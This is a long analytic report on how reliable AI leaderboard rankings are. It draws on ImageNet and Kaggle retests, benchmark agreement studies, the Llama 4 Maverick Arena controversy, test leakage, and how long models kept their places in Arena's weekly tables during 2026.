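The overall order of the models barely changed, but the top of the ImageNet ranking did. The old leader came third on the new images, and the model that had been fourth came first. The two had been 0.4 points apart on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the leader kept first place, and its lead over the model in sixth grew from 1.3 points to 2.5.

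### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Rebuilding a test takes a lot of work, so later researchers looked for retests that already existed. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs one in every contest. It divides each test set in two, and entrants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. One part determines a public ranking that entrants see during the competition, and the other stays hidden until the end and decides the winner. Entrants can submit many times and keep whatever raises their public score, so any harm from reusing a test should appear in the public ranking.

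*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little overfitting in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The paper compared public and private scores across all submissions, then among the top tenth, and then against what chance alone would produce. Even among the best submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the competitions with larger gaps had tiny test sets, in one case 100 private examples, or had split the data unevenly, as in a contest about brain recordings where the public and private parts came from different people.

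Roelofs and colleagues deliberately left out changes in rank, which Kaggle users call the shake-up. When many entrants have nearly the same public score, deviations of a fraction of a point are enough to scramble their order, even if nobody has tuned to the test.

A contest to detect the Higgs boson in simulated particle-physics data drew nearly 2,000 participants. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team that led the public ranking finished eighth on the private one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and its results showed a sharp peak on the public data that was missing from the private data. When researchers redrew the test data, the eventual winner stayed first, while the teams in second and third could have changed places but were well ahead of fourth.

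A noisy retest tends to lower a leader's rank, because a model in first place can only stay there or drop. *MS MARCO* (2021) took the system that ranked first on a public search leaderboard, based on 5,793 queries, and ranked it again on 45 private ones. On average it came fourth by one measure of search quality and third by another. The drop could mean that the system had been tuned to the public queries, but with only 45 queries, even the best system would often miss first place.

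Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, found a larger average gap between public and private scores, of 5% to 10%. They covered a wider range of competitions, including forecasting contests in which the private test lay in the future. In a contest to predict Walmart's daily sales, many of the leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen every June. In June 2016 the expected rise did not come, and those teams ranked poorly. In a stock-price contest run by the trading firm Optiver, public scores improved until they were nearly perfect, while scores on later market data got only slightly better. These teams had fitted their models to one period, and conditions changed in the next. Someone who uses a leaderboard to predict how a model will do on next year's work faces a similar problem, and a bigger test set wouldn't solve it.

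### Different benchmarks, same models

Switching to another benchmark is a harsher retest than using new questions on the same one, because the skill being tested changes too. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ordered models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put models in exactly the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Agreement was therefore surprisingly little lower when the benchmarks covered different subjects.

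*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found almost the same level of agreement between benchmarks as Epoch did, using different models and tests. The study covered 61 openly available models and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. Agreement between two benchmarks averaged 0.52 on Kendall's tau, a different measure from the one behind Epoch's 0.73. A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree about which model is better for 76% of pairs of models. If scores roughly follow bell curves, Epoch's 0.73 translates to a tau of about 0.54, or 77% of pairs.

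Zhang and colleagues then asked how much of the disagreement came from preparation. Developers choose different training data, some of which resembles a given test more closely. To remove that advantage, the researchers gave every model the same short extra training on example questions from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means agreement on 88% of pairs of models. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, had agreed least with the others, with an average tau of 0.23, which rose to 0.74 after the extra training. One underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 86% after.

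On this evidence, about half of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from how well each model's training happened to suit each test. A jump on one benchmark may reflect that fit, in which case it will shrink on the others. The study is a limited guide to the leading models. Its largest model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. Extra training also changes the models, so the new ranking shows how good each one could become, and a customer who uses a model as sold may care more about the ranking before that training. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment on many commercial models, because some companies do not easily allow such training.

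### Steady overall, unsteady at the top

If two benchmarks agree about three pairs of models in four, rank jumps ought to carry over fairly well. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a gloomier conclusion. Oh took ten public leaderboards, picked the 20 best models on eight of them and 14 models on each of the two smallest, and compared the models two at a time. The leaderboards covered language, images, video, speech, tables of data and forecasting. In each pair, the model with the higher average had to pass three checks:

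- its lead had to exceed a fifth of the typical variation in the gap from task to task;
- it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks;
- reversing the order had to require the removal of more than 20% of the tasks.

A pair that failed any of these counted as fragile, and on average 54% of pairs did. The two language-model leaderboards had lower rates than most, at 39% for the MMLU test and 44% for LiveBench, while a forecasting leaderboard had the highest, at 75%. The top two models on MMLU were less than a tenth of a percentage point apart.

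A fragile ranking can still be correct. A model that is excellent at mathematics and slightly weaker at everything else may have the best average, yet it would fail the second check. Each pair also has three chances to fail, one for each check. On MMLU, the failure rate for each individual check was at most 35% of pairs.

Oh also argues that longer benchmarks won't help, since the failure rate on MMLU stayed about the same whether the calculation used 7 of its 57 subjects or all of them. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that more tasks reduce luck. All three of Oh's checks measure how uneven a lead is, using proportions such as the share of tasks a model wins, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't change a proportion on average. A longer test can therefore establish that an uneven lead is real without making it more even.

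Where the failures occurred matters most for rank jumps. On MMLU the failure rate was highest among the ten best models and fell steadily as Oh widened the comparison to the best 60. Epoch AI warns that its own figures also depend on the range of models compared. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models so far apart in the same order. Rankings on a benchmark that covers only recent models can differ much more from those on the others.

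To estimate how strong this effect can be, suppose that a model's score on any benchmark is its general ability plus a part specific to that benchmark, which includes preparation, subject mix and noise. Scores on two benchmarks are then correlated only through general ability, so their correlation follows the reliability formula, with the benchmark-specific part in place of the noise.

Suppose ability has a standard deviation of 12 points across a wide field of models, and the part of a score peculiar to each benchmark has a variance of 48, or a standard deviation of about 7 points. The correlation between two benchmarks is then 144/(144 + 48), or 0.75, and they put 77% of pairs of models in the same order, much as in the two studies above. Among only the leading models, whose abilities have a standard deviation of 3 points, the peculiar part is as large as before, so the correlation falls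 to 9/57, or 0.16. The benchmarks then agree on 55% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

We can use the same figures to estimate how much of a lead should last. On average, a model that scores 10 points above the mean of the whole field on one benchmark will score about 7.5 points above it on another, while a model that scores 5 points above the mean of the leaders will keep less than one point of that lead. These numbers are invented, but on real leaderboards the leaders are also always closer together than the field as a whole. Epoch's 0.73 is therefore too high for judging a jump from fourth place to first, though it suits a jump from the middle of the table into the leading group.

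Single benchmarks also separate models more reliably when the gaps between them are large. SWE-bench Verified divides its 173 entries into 15 tiers, but 13 entries share the top tier. On the new ImageNet images, a 26-point gap between models remained, but a 0.4-point gap disappeared. The Higgs contest is an exception, because redrawing the data could show that its winner was ahead of the rest.

### Gains that survive the wrong retest

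A gain can also stay inflated on new questions if their format is familiar. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, none trained for chat. For the same amount of computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After all the models received the same extra training on similar tasks, both gaps shrank to about half a point.

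The researchers also kept the questions and changed the format. Two tests, one of school science and one of common sense, normally score a model by which answer it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage in that format. When the researchers listed the four possible answers and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models pulled ahead by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were the same in both formats. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests. Their lead would have held up in a retest with fresh multiple-choice questions but might have disappeared in any other format.

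According to Oh, Lunardi and colleagues found in 2025 that language models scored substantially lower on paraphrased questions with the same meaning. Gema and colleagues found errors in MMLU, and correcting them changed the models' ranking. A retest that reuses a benchmark's phrasing or errors will reproduce any advantage they gave a model.

A score can fall on a retest because the model was lucky the first time, because questions had leaked, because the lab published the best of several versions, or because the new test is slightly harder, and the fall alone doesn't show which. Recht and colleagues could rule out tuning to the original test only because they had run more than sixty models on the new ImageNet images and saw that the best ones lost least. Anyone checking a lab's jump should therefore also run rival models and the lab's earlier models on the new questions, and check whether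 the new model's lead over them shrank, because its own score will often drop even when the whole lead is real.

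## Gains produced by choosing what to submit and by tuning to the test

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The announcement, reprinted by Willison (2025), gave Llama 4 Maverick an Arena rating of 1417, which put it in second place, and mentioned that an "experimental chat version" had earned that rating. The publicly downloadable Maverick was a different version, and it placed 32nd when Arena tested it.

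This fall happened mainly because Meta released a different model from the one it had entered in Arena, and the released model did not do well there. Luck played little part, since the experimental version won enough votes to come second and would probably have kept winning them.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) tracks Maverick's Arena ranks over the week after launch. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released model's rank on a combined index.

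| Ranking | Version of Maverick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | experimental | 2nd |
| Arena with style control | experimental | 5th |
| Arena, 12 April 2025 | released | 32nd |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, at release | released | 15th of 101 |

Arena's style control corrects for the votes that an answer wins by being long or neatly formatted. It lowered the experimental version by only three places, so most of that version's advantage over the released one came from something else. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

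Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained on test sets. He said the uneven quality users reported came from services that had not yet set the model up properly. Faulty set-ups could have lowered the released version's rank, but they don't explain why Meta entered a different model.

The released Maverick was probably better than its 32nd place suggests. Artificial Analysis scored it 49, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch's index put it in the top sixth. The Decoder pointed out that Arena then ranked the older Qwen 2.5 above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that many neighbouring scores were nearly equal. Meta also lost some trust over the episode. When it launched Muse Spark a year later with strong scores, Fortune (2026) added that independent experts would have to confirm them.

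### Testing many versions in private

Arena lets companies enter unreleased models in its blind votes under code names, see how they rate, and then decide which to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, traced these code names from January to March 2025. They found 27 private Meta models on Arena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 43 when they included Arena's image leaderboard. Google had ten, and no university laboratory had any. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained to Arena about how rarely its models were shown to users.

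Cohere then tried the method itself, entering two identical copies of one of its models without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, then called LMArena, correctly replied that the first result was ordinary noise. Each rating had a margin of about 21 points either way, so if these are 95% intervals, the gap between the ratings has a standard error of about 15 points. But a company that may publish either rating will publish the higher one, so noise alone can raise its published score. The second result is harder to attribute to chance because the gap is a little over twice its standard error.

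The two sides disagreed most about how much a company gains by testing many versions. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from only ten. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and argued that it disappears as new votes come in.

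These figures measure different things. LMArena simulated identical models, so its 11 points come entirely from the winner's curse. The top score among 50 equally good entries is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, close to that of Carbon's rating in November 2026. For 27 versions, the same calculation gives about 10 points, which is small on Arena's scale but larger than the seven-point gap between Carbon and Argon.

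Singh and colleagues simulated versions whose scores varied more. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so a 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The 100-point figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. LMArena objected that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two larger models is compatible with a standard deviation of 27 points, but one pair is weak evidence for it.

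Suppose the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 27 points, and vote noise alone has a standard deviation of 5. Because variances add, noise makes up 25/729, or about 3%, of the variance among the scores. Less than two of the 50 points would then be luck. The rest would remain however many new votes came in, because the company would have found a version that Arena's users prefer.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this point in Arena's defence, arguing that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair answer for readers who want to know which model chats best with Arena's users. It is less reassuring for readers who treat the ranking as a measure of general ability, because one version of a model can beat the others by being more pleasing without being more capable, as Maverick's experimental version seems to have done.

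### Seeing the questions in advance

A company can also tune a model to Arena by learning what people ask there. When a model runs on its maker's own servers, the maker receives every question put to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often for users' sake, and that the biggest companies tend to make them. It also objected that the researchers had undercounted open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. The version of the paper dated 13 May 2025 gives 29.7% for models that anyone can download and 8.9% for those that are fully open source, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

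Old questions are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations in the training mix. They had GPT-4o judge each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users.

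| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's abstract reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, because it uses a language model as judge rather than human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6% with Arena's rankings, but that figure describes models in general and may not hold for models trained on this kind of question.

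The flat MMLU scores show that the model's knowledge did not improve, but MMLU does not test whether it became more helpful in conversation. The experiment also started from a small model with no Arena data, and a leading lab that already trains on millions of conversations would presumably gain much less. So the 112% gain is good evidence that a model can learn Arena's questions, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many places any real model has gained that way.

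### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for instance to three. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every company may test several versions, which suggests that its earlier policy was unclear on this.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 Arena strengthened its filter against repeated questions, which removes about 10% of votes, and improved the weighting that corrects for some models appearing less often than others. In September 2025 it added a "preliminary" label for models that collected votes anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in.

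Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, also addresses the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

The policy still lets companies test any number of private versions and withdraw a version before its rating settles. Arena also still shares conversations with them when it tests unreleased models. The rules stop a company from publishing one model's score under another's name, but allow it to publish the best score from many versions.

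New votes gradually dilute the luck in a selected rating. If 3,000 votes gathered before release overstate a rating by 11 points and the next 3,000 are unbiased, weighting all the votes equally leaves an overstatement of about 5.5 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about one point. If a company releases a new model every few weeks, its models may never collect that many votes.

### Why labs keep tuning

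People in the field use "benchmaxxing" to mean spending effort on a benchmark itself. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models it as a game between labs that each have a model. The labs know the general quality of each model, but the leaderboard's owner does not. A lab can raise its score by putting effort into training for the benchmark, and its reward depends only on its rank.

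The main assumptions describe how that training works:

- a better model scores higher for the same amount of training;
- extra training helps less and less, and scores eventually level off;
- a weaker model does not find it easier to catch up as the target score rises;
- each further unit of training costs at least as much as the one before.

The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no lab could do better by changing only its own effort. In any such equilibrium, the models must rank in order of quality. The lab in last place gains nothing from tuning to the test if it stays last, so it doesn't tune. The lab above it then stays ahead without tuning, so it stops too, and the same reasoning applies to each lab up to the top. The only possible equilibrium is one where no lab tunes to the test and the ranking is correct.

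That equilibrium fails as soon as some lab finds the higher place worth the effort of tuning past its neighbour. The lab tunes, the neighbour has reason to respond, and the ranking doesn't settle. The order may then reflect who tuned most recently as well as whose model is best. Chen and colleagues expect this where models' scores are close together, either because a test has become too easy or because it is still too hard for everyone. Luck also affects rank most when scores are close, so both tuning and luck are reasons to doubt that a one-place rise there reflects a better model.

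The result is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that current benchmarks induce games without an equilibrium. The theorem applies only when overtaking takes little effort relative to the reward, and nobody has measured the reward for a place on a leaderboard. It also covers only equilibria in which each lab settles on a single level of effort, and it leaves out noise in the scores. The model explains why tuning might never stop, but readers can't use it to work out how many places in a given table are wrong.

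Chen and colleagues propose that the leaderboard's owner give every model the same extra training on the benchmark before testing it. The same treatment made benchmarks agree more closely in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. It makes each lab's own preparation matter less, because it brings all the models near the point where more training stops helping. Chen and colleagues tried this on Winogrande, a test of common sense, with models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Without the common training, 18 extra steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing it would have taken at least 384,668 more.

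That last number is extrapolated from fitted curves, so only its rough size matters. Like Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the remedy is also hard to apply in practice because outsiders can't train many commercial models.

### Leaked questions and faulty tests

A lab can also raise its benchmark score unintentionally. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful test of coding. According to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

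Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to 50 of the 500 problems and would have solved 70% of those anyway. Perfect recall adds 15 solved problems, or three percentage points, which is almost four times the median rise in the record during 2025. The faulty tests may increase this gain, because a test can reject a correct solution that lacks a detail of the original repair, such as a function name, and a model that has seen the repair can supply that detail.

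The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle found little harm from years of reusing the same tests, but they covered models trained on a fixed set of examples. Language models learn from huge collections of text that may contain the test. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work at Kaggle, report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) that every major language model they tried knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets in detail. They propose counting a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model. Under this strict rule, even private questions would count as leaked after their first use on a company's servers, whether or not the company keeps them.

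Labs can also differ in how they run a test. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had changed the set-up in ways that Reiter thought were perhaps defensible but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Why shrinkage does not remove it

Adding questions reduces luck but not this kind of gain. A version of SWE-bench Verified with 50,000 tasks instead of 500 would have a tenth of the noise. But if a tenth of the larger set had also leaked, the three points from memory would remain, and the narrower confidence interval would be centered on a score that is too high.

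Shrinkage also does little to correct for tuning. If two models would both score 70 without tuning, and tuning raises one of them to 75, then with a reference mean of 65 and a reliability of 0.9, their scores shrink to 74 and 69.5. The tuned model still leads by 4.5 points instead of tying. Estimating reliability from a second set of the same kind of questions makes the correction even weaker, because the tuned model does well on both sets and the calculation treats its advantage as real ability.

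Unlike luck, tuning also consistently helps the labs with more private tests, more of the users' questions and more staff to work on a benchmark. Its gains can carry over to a lab's next model, so a lab that stays near the top of one leaderboard through several releases may be good at that leaderboard in particular. A forecaster predicting only next month's Arena ranking should not discount these gains. A forecaster predicting how the models will do at other work should discount them separately from luck, using other evidence to decide by how much.

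### What a reader can check

The quickest check is whether the leaderboard entry is the product on sale. Words such as "experimental" or "preview" after a model's name are a reason to wait for the public version's score. On Arena, a reader can also look for the preliminary label and compare the model's rank with and without style control. For a fixed test, it matters whether the lab or an outsider ran it, and whether rivals had the same tools and number of attempts.

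If a tenth of a benchmark's tests reject correct work, a model without access to the expected answers should score no higher than about 90%. A score well above that suggests that the model had access to the answers, or at least learned the tests' quirks. Where tasks are dated, a model that does much better than its rivals on problems published before its training ended, but no better on later ones, was probably trained on some of the earlier problems.

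A model may do worse on a newer or private benchmark than on a public one because the two test different things. If the part of a score peculiar to each benchmark has a standard deviation of 7 points, a model's scores on two benchmarks will typically differ by around 10 points without any tuning, so one such shortfall is weak evidence of tuning. Tuning becomes the likelier explanation when four models in a row from the same lab score 10 points lower on private tests than expected from their public scores, and rival labs' models do not.

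## How long models keep their places on live leaderboards

People keep voting on Arena's models for months after launch, which retests new models without new questions. The Chinese technology press publishes Arena's ratings every week. Seven summaries by IT之家 and one by 杨 (2026), in *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, cover eight separate weeks between early July and late November 2026. Readers can use them to follow the same models over time and distinguish places lost because a model's own rating fell from places lost because better models arrived.

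### Steady ratings, falling places

The table shows seven models on Arena's overall leaderboard. The first set of figures comes from IT之家's summary for 31 August to 6 September, and the second comes from its summary for 16–22 November.

| Model | Rating, September | Votes | Place | Rating, November | Votes | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ±5 | 27,189 | 1 | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 | 6 |
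| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1505 ±4 | 72,099 | 2 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ±11 | 2,906 | 3 | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1502 ±4 | 60,103 | 4 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1489 ±5 | 18,090 | 12 | 1488 ±4 | 44,364 | 22 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1482 ±7 | 7,668 | 20 | 1482 ±5 | 34,708 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1480 ±6 | 13,346 | 22 | 1484 ±4 | 40,248 | 26 |

On average, the models' ratings fell by 0.6 points and their ranks dropped by nearly seven places. Qwen 3.8 Max dropped four places even though its rating rose by four points.

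Six newer models that were not on the leaderboard in early September pushed the four Claude models down: Google's Carbon, Argon and Neon, Meta's Muse Wonder, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The four Claude models stayed in the same order among themselves. If all four had kept their September ratings, they would have ranked 5th, 7th, 8th and 10th in November instead of 6th, 8th, 9th and 10th. The newer models therefore account for 20 of the 23 places the four lost.

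Models lose their places quickly because the ratings are so close together. In early September, 15 points separated first place from tenth. By late November the leader's rating had risen by 20 points, so a model could keep the same rating and still drop out of the top ten. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash entered in 8th place in September with a rating of 1494. Its rating had risen to 1497 by mid-November, after about 57,000 more votes, but a week later it was out of the top ten.

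Fable 5's rating was just as steady from July to November. IT之家 reported it as 1505 in early July, and it was between 1504 and 1509 at the start of August, in early September, in mid-October and in all three November tables. The model ranked first in the July, August and September tables, joint third in October, and fifth and sixth in November.

A big lead did not last longer than a small one. Fable 5 stayed first for at least nine weeks, although it was never more than four points ahead in the tables from that period. Arena added Argon on 30 September. Argon led by 18 points in mid-October but had lost first place to Carbon by mid-November. How long a model leads depends mostly on when the next strong release comes, which is hard to predict from the size of its lead.

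### Newcomers whose own ratings fell

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max looks stable in the table only because the table starts in September. Arena added it on 2 August, and IT之家 reported it in 5th place with a rating of 1496 in that week's ranking. Five weeks later it was 22nd with 1480. Had it kept its first rating, it would have been 7th, so it lost two places because other models overtook it and fifteen because its own rating fell. New models usually enter with a margin of about ±10, so a 16-point drop is more than ordinary luck would explain. The rating later settled at 1484.

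Falls like this were more common on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, where users compare web pages and apps that the models build. The next table shows the first ratings of five models that were new there in early September, beside the ratings IT之家 reported for 9–15 November.

| Model | First rating | Votes | Place | Later rating | Votes | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1797 ±24 | 1,199 | 1 | 1764 ±9 | 8,470 | 5 |
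| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1762 ±16 | 2,275 | 2 | 1742 ±8 | 9,800 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 1686 ±16 | 1,868 | 4 | 1676 ±6 | 22,099 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 1626 ±14 | 2,158 | 9 | 1624 ±7 | 11,380 | 29 |
| Hy4 Preview | 1621 ±16 | 1,661 | 12 | 1632 ±10 | 4,601 | 26 |

The higher a model started, the further it fell, and the lowest of the five rose. Regression to the mean produces this pattern. A straight line fitted to the five pairs has a slope of 0.8, so a model that started 10 points above the group's average was typically 8 points above it two months later.

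Sampling noise is too small to explain the whole effect. The first ratings span 176 points, and their margins of error imply that noise made up only about 1% of the variance among them. Noise alone should therefore have pulled the models about 1% closer together, but they moved 20% closer. Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell by more than their first margins of error, which noise alone should cause for about one model in twenty.

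Something else must have changed between the first votes and the later ones. The people who try a model in its first days may ask for different things from those who come later. Astra's first opponents were also mostly much weaker, and models of similar strength arrived only in the following weeks. A rating based on beating weak models is less reliable than one based on matches between equals. Arena could also have narrowed the whole scale, but that would not explain why Kimi K3, an older model near the middle of the group, fell from 1674 to 1658 over the same period. Five models are too few to decide between these explanations, and the slope of 0.8 could easily be 0.7 or 0.9 in another set of models.

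Astra's rank fell more because its rating dropped than because new models arrived. By 22 November it was 7th, but with its first rating it would have been 3rd. Lower-placed models again lost places mainly because others overtook them. Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 went from 4th to 20th as its rating fell from 1686 to 1674. At 1686 it would have been between 15th and 17th, so its own fall accounts for three to five of the sixteen places it lost. Kimi K3, which took first place in mid-July according to IT之家, was 2nd in early August with 1676 and 23rd by late November with 1658. Its lost points also account for only three to five places.

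A model can also keep its rank while losing most of its lead. Claude Fable 5.2 entered in mid-November with 1838 ±21, and IT之家 described its 23-point lead over Opus 5.5 as clear. The lead was five points a week later and two points the week after that, when the ratings were 1822 and 1820. Fable 5.2 stayed first throughout, so the ranking alone did not show the change.

### How votes narrow the interval

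Arena's margins of error can be estimated fairly closely from the number of votes. A seven-point gap corresponds to about one percentage point in the share of wins, and the standard error of a share near 50% is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The 95% margin is therefore roughly 681 points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Model and week | Votes | Margin from the formula | Margin listed |
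|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, early September | 2,906 | ±12.6 | ±11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, late November | 4,262 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| Claude Fable 5, early July | 7,252 | ±8.0 | ±8 |
| Kimi K3, early September | 18,090 | ±5.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5, late November | 45,315 | ±3.2 | ±4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, late November | 84,188 | ±2.3 | ±3 |

The close match in most rows suggests that the listed margins are 95% intervals, since 90% intervals would be about a sixth narrower. With many votes, the listed margins shrink more slowly than the formula predicts. The formula leaves out errors in the opponents' ratings, which probably become noticeable once a model has tens of thousands of votes.

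Bringing the margin of error down to ±5 takes about 18,000 votes. Argon took up to six weeks to get more than that, and by then Carbon had overtaken it. At the current pace of releases, a model's rating often becomes precise only after the model has lost the lead.

An unchanged rating is evidence of persistence only if the vote count has grown. Some ratings never become precise because the votes stop. Carbon was rated 1526 in mid-November and 1527 in each of the next two weeks, while its vote count went from 4,273 to 4,262 to 4,255. Arena was publishing a rating from the same four thousand votes each time. (The small declines may come from Arena's filter against repeated questions.) Argon collected about 8,000 new votes over the same period. On the front-end leaderboard, the older entry for Qwen 3.8 Max stayed at 1670 or 1671 from September to the end of November, but it gained only about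 130 votes.

By that standard, the best evidence in the first table comes from Fable 5.1, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Each gained between 19,000 and 27,000 votes, far more than it had at the start, and none moved by more than four points.

Published ratings also react slowly to change because they pool every vote a model has received. Fable 5 went from 1507 on 27,189 votes to 1504 on 45,315. If all votes count equally, the 18,126 new votes alone give a rating of about 1500, seven points below the earlier rating. Chance usually produces gaps of up to about that size, so this is weak evidence of a real decline. The same calculation gives GPT-6 Astra a rating of about 1759 on its later front-end votes, which is 38 points below its first rating, compared with the 33 shown in the table.

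### What the weekly tables leave out

The press summaries print the ten highest models and the Chinese models among the top thirty. Of the ten models that led the overall leaderboard in early September, only five have a printed rating in November. One of the missing models is Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which was fifth in September with a rating of 1499 ±10 on 3,240 votes that may well have been partly luck. Models whose ratings dropped are more likely to disappear from the tables, so the models that remain make ratings look steadier than they are. Arena also removes models for reasons unrelated to their scores. Under its rules, if a company gets an early score published and doesn't release the model within two weeks, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it is released.

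The summaries can also mislabel models as new. In the last week of November, IT之家 announced Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) as a new entry in third place. A week earlier, Neon (High) had been third with 1513 points from 5,555 votes, and xHigh had 1512 points from 5,611 votes. Their front-end vote counts were also almost the same, at 2,305 and 2,308, so Arena had most likely renamed the setting. The same summary said Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash had entered the front-end leaderboard for the first time, in 30th place, although IT之家 had put it 25th two weeks before. Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th overall in mid-November, off the list a week later, and back as a new entry in 30th the week after that, with 1482 points both before and after its absence. Counting these as debuts would overstate the number of arrivals and departures.

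Ratings can also move when Arena changes its method. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had turned into a contest between two models partway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and the model from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies, and it corrected for both. It also warned that scores might shift slightly as it added older votes of this kind over the following month. On 18 November it changed how it scores models on its agent leaderboard, which ranks them on longer tasks, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Fable 5.2's score there fell from 30.5% to 27.4% that week, and the summaries don't show whether its earlier score had been lucky or the scale had changed. Ratings on the overall leaderboard stayed steady across the three November tables, so a change of scale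 is less of a worry there.

### What a proper study would measure

A study of persistence would include every newly listed model, even those that later disappear. It would record each model's first rating and, after a fixed period such as four or twelve weeks, compute a second from later votes only. Persistence would be the slope of the second rating on the first, with both measured from a suitable reference mean. The study would also separate places lost to new arrivals from those lost to changes in the model's own rating, which the September and November tables make possible for a few models.

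Arena has released much of the necessary data in its Leaderboard Dataset, which contains every leaderboard it has published, with dates. Arena uses it to show how fast the field moves. The average rating of the top five models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 less than three years later, or roughly 14 points a month. At that pace, the field would close an 18-point lead like Argon's in about five weeks, close to how long Argon stayed first. Each rating in the dataset pools all of a model's votes, so a researcher would have to work out how much the later votes contributed or obtain the individual votes.

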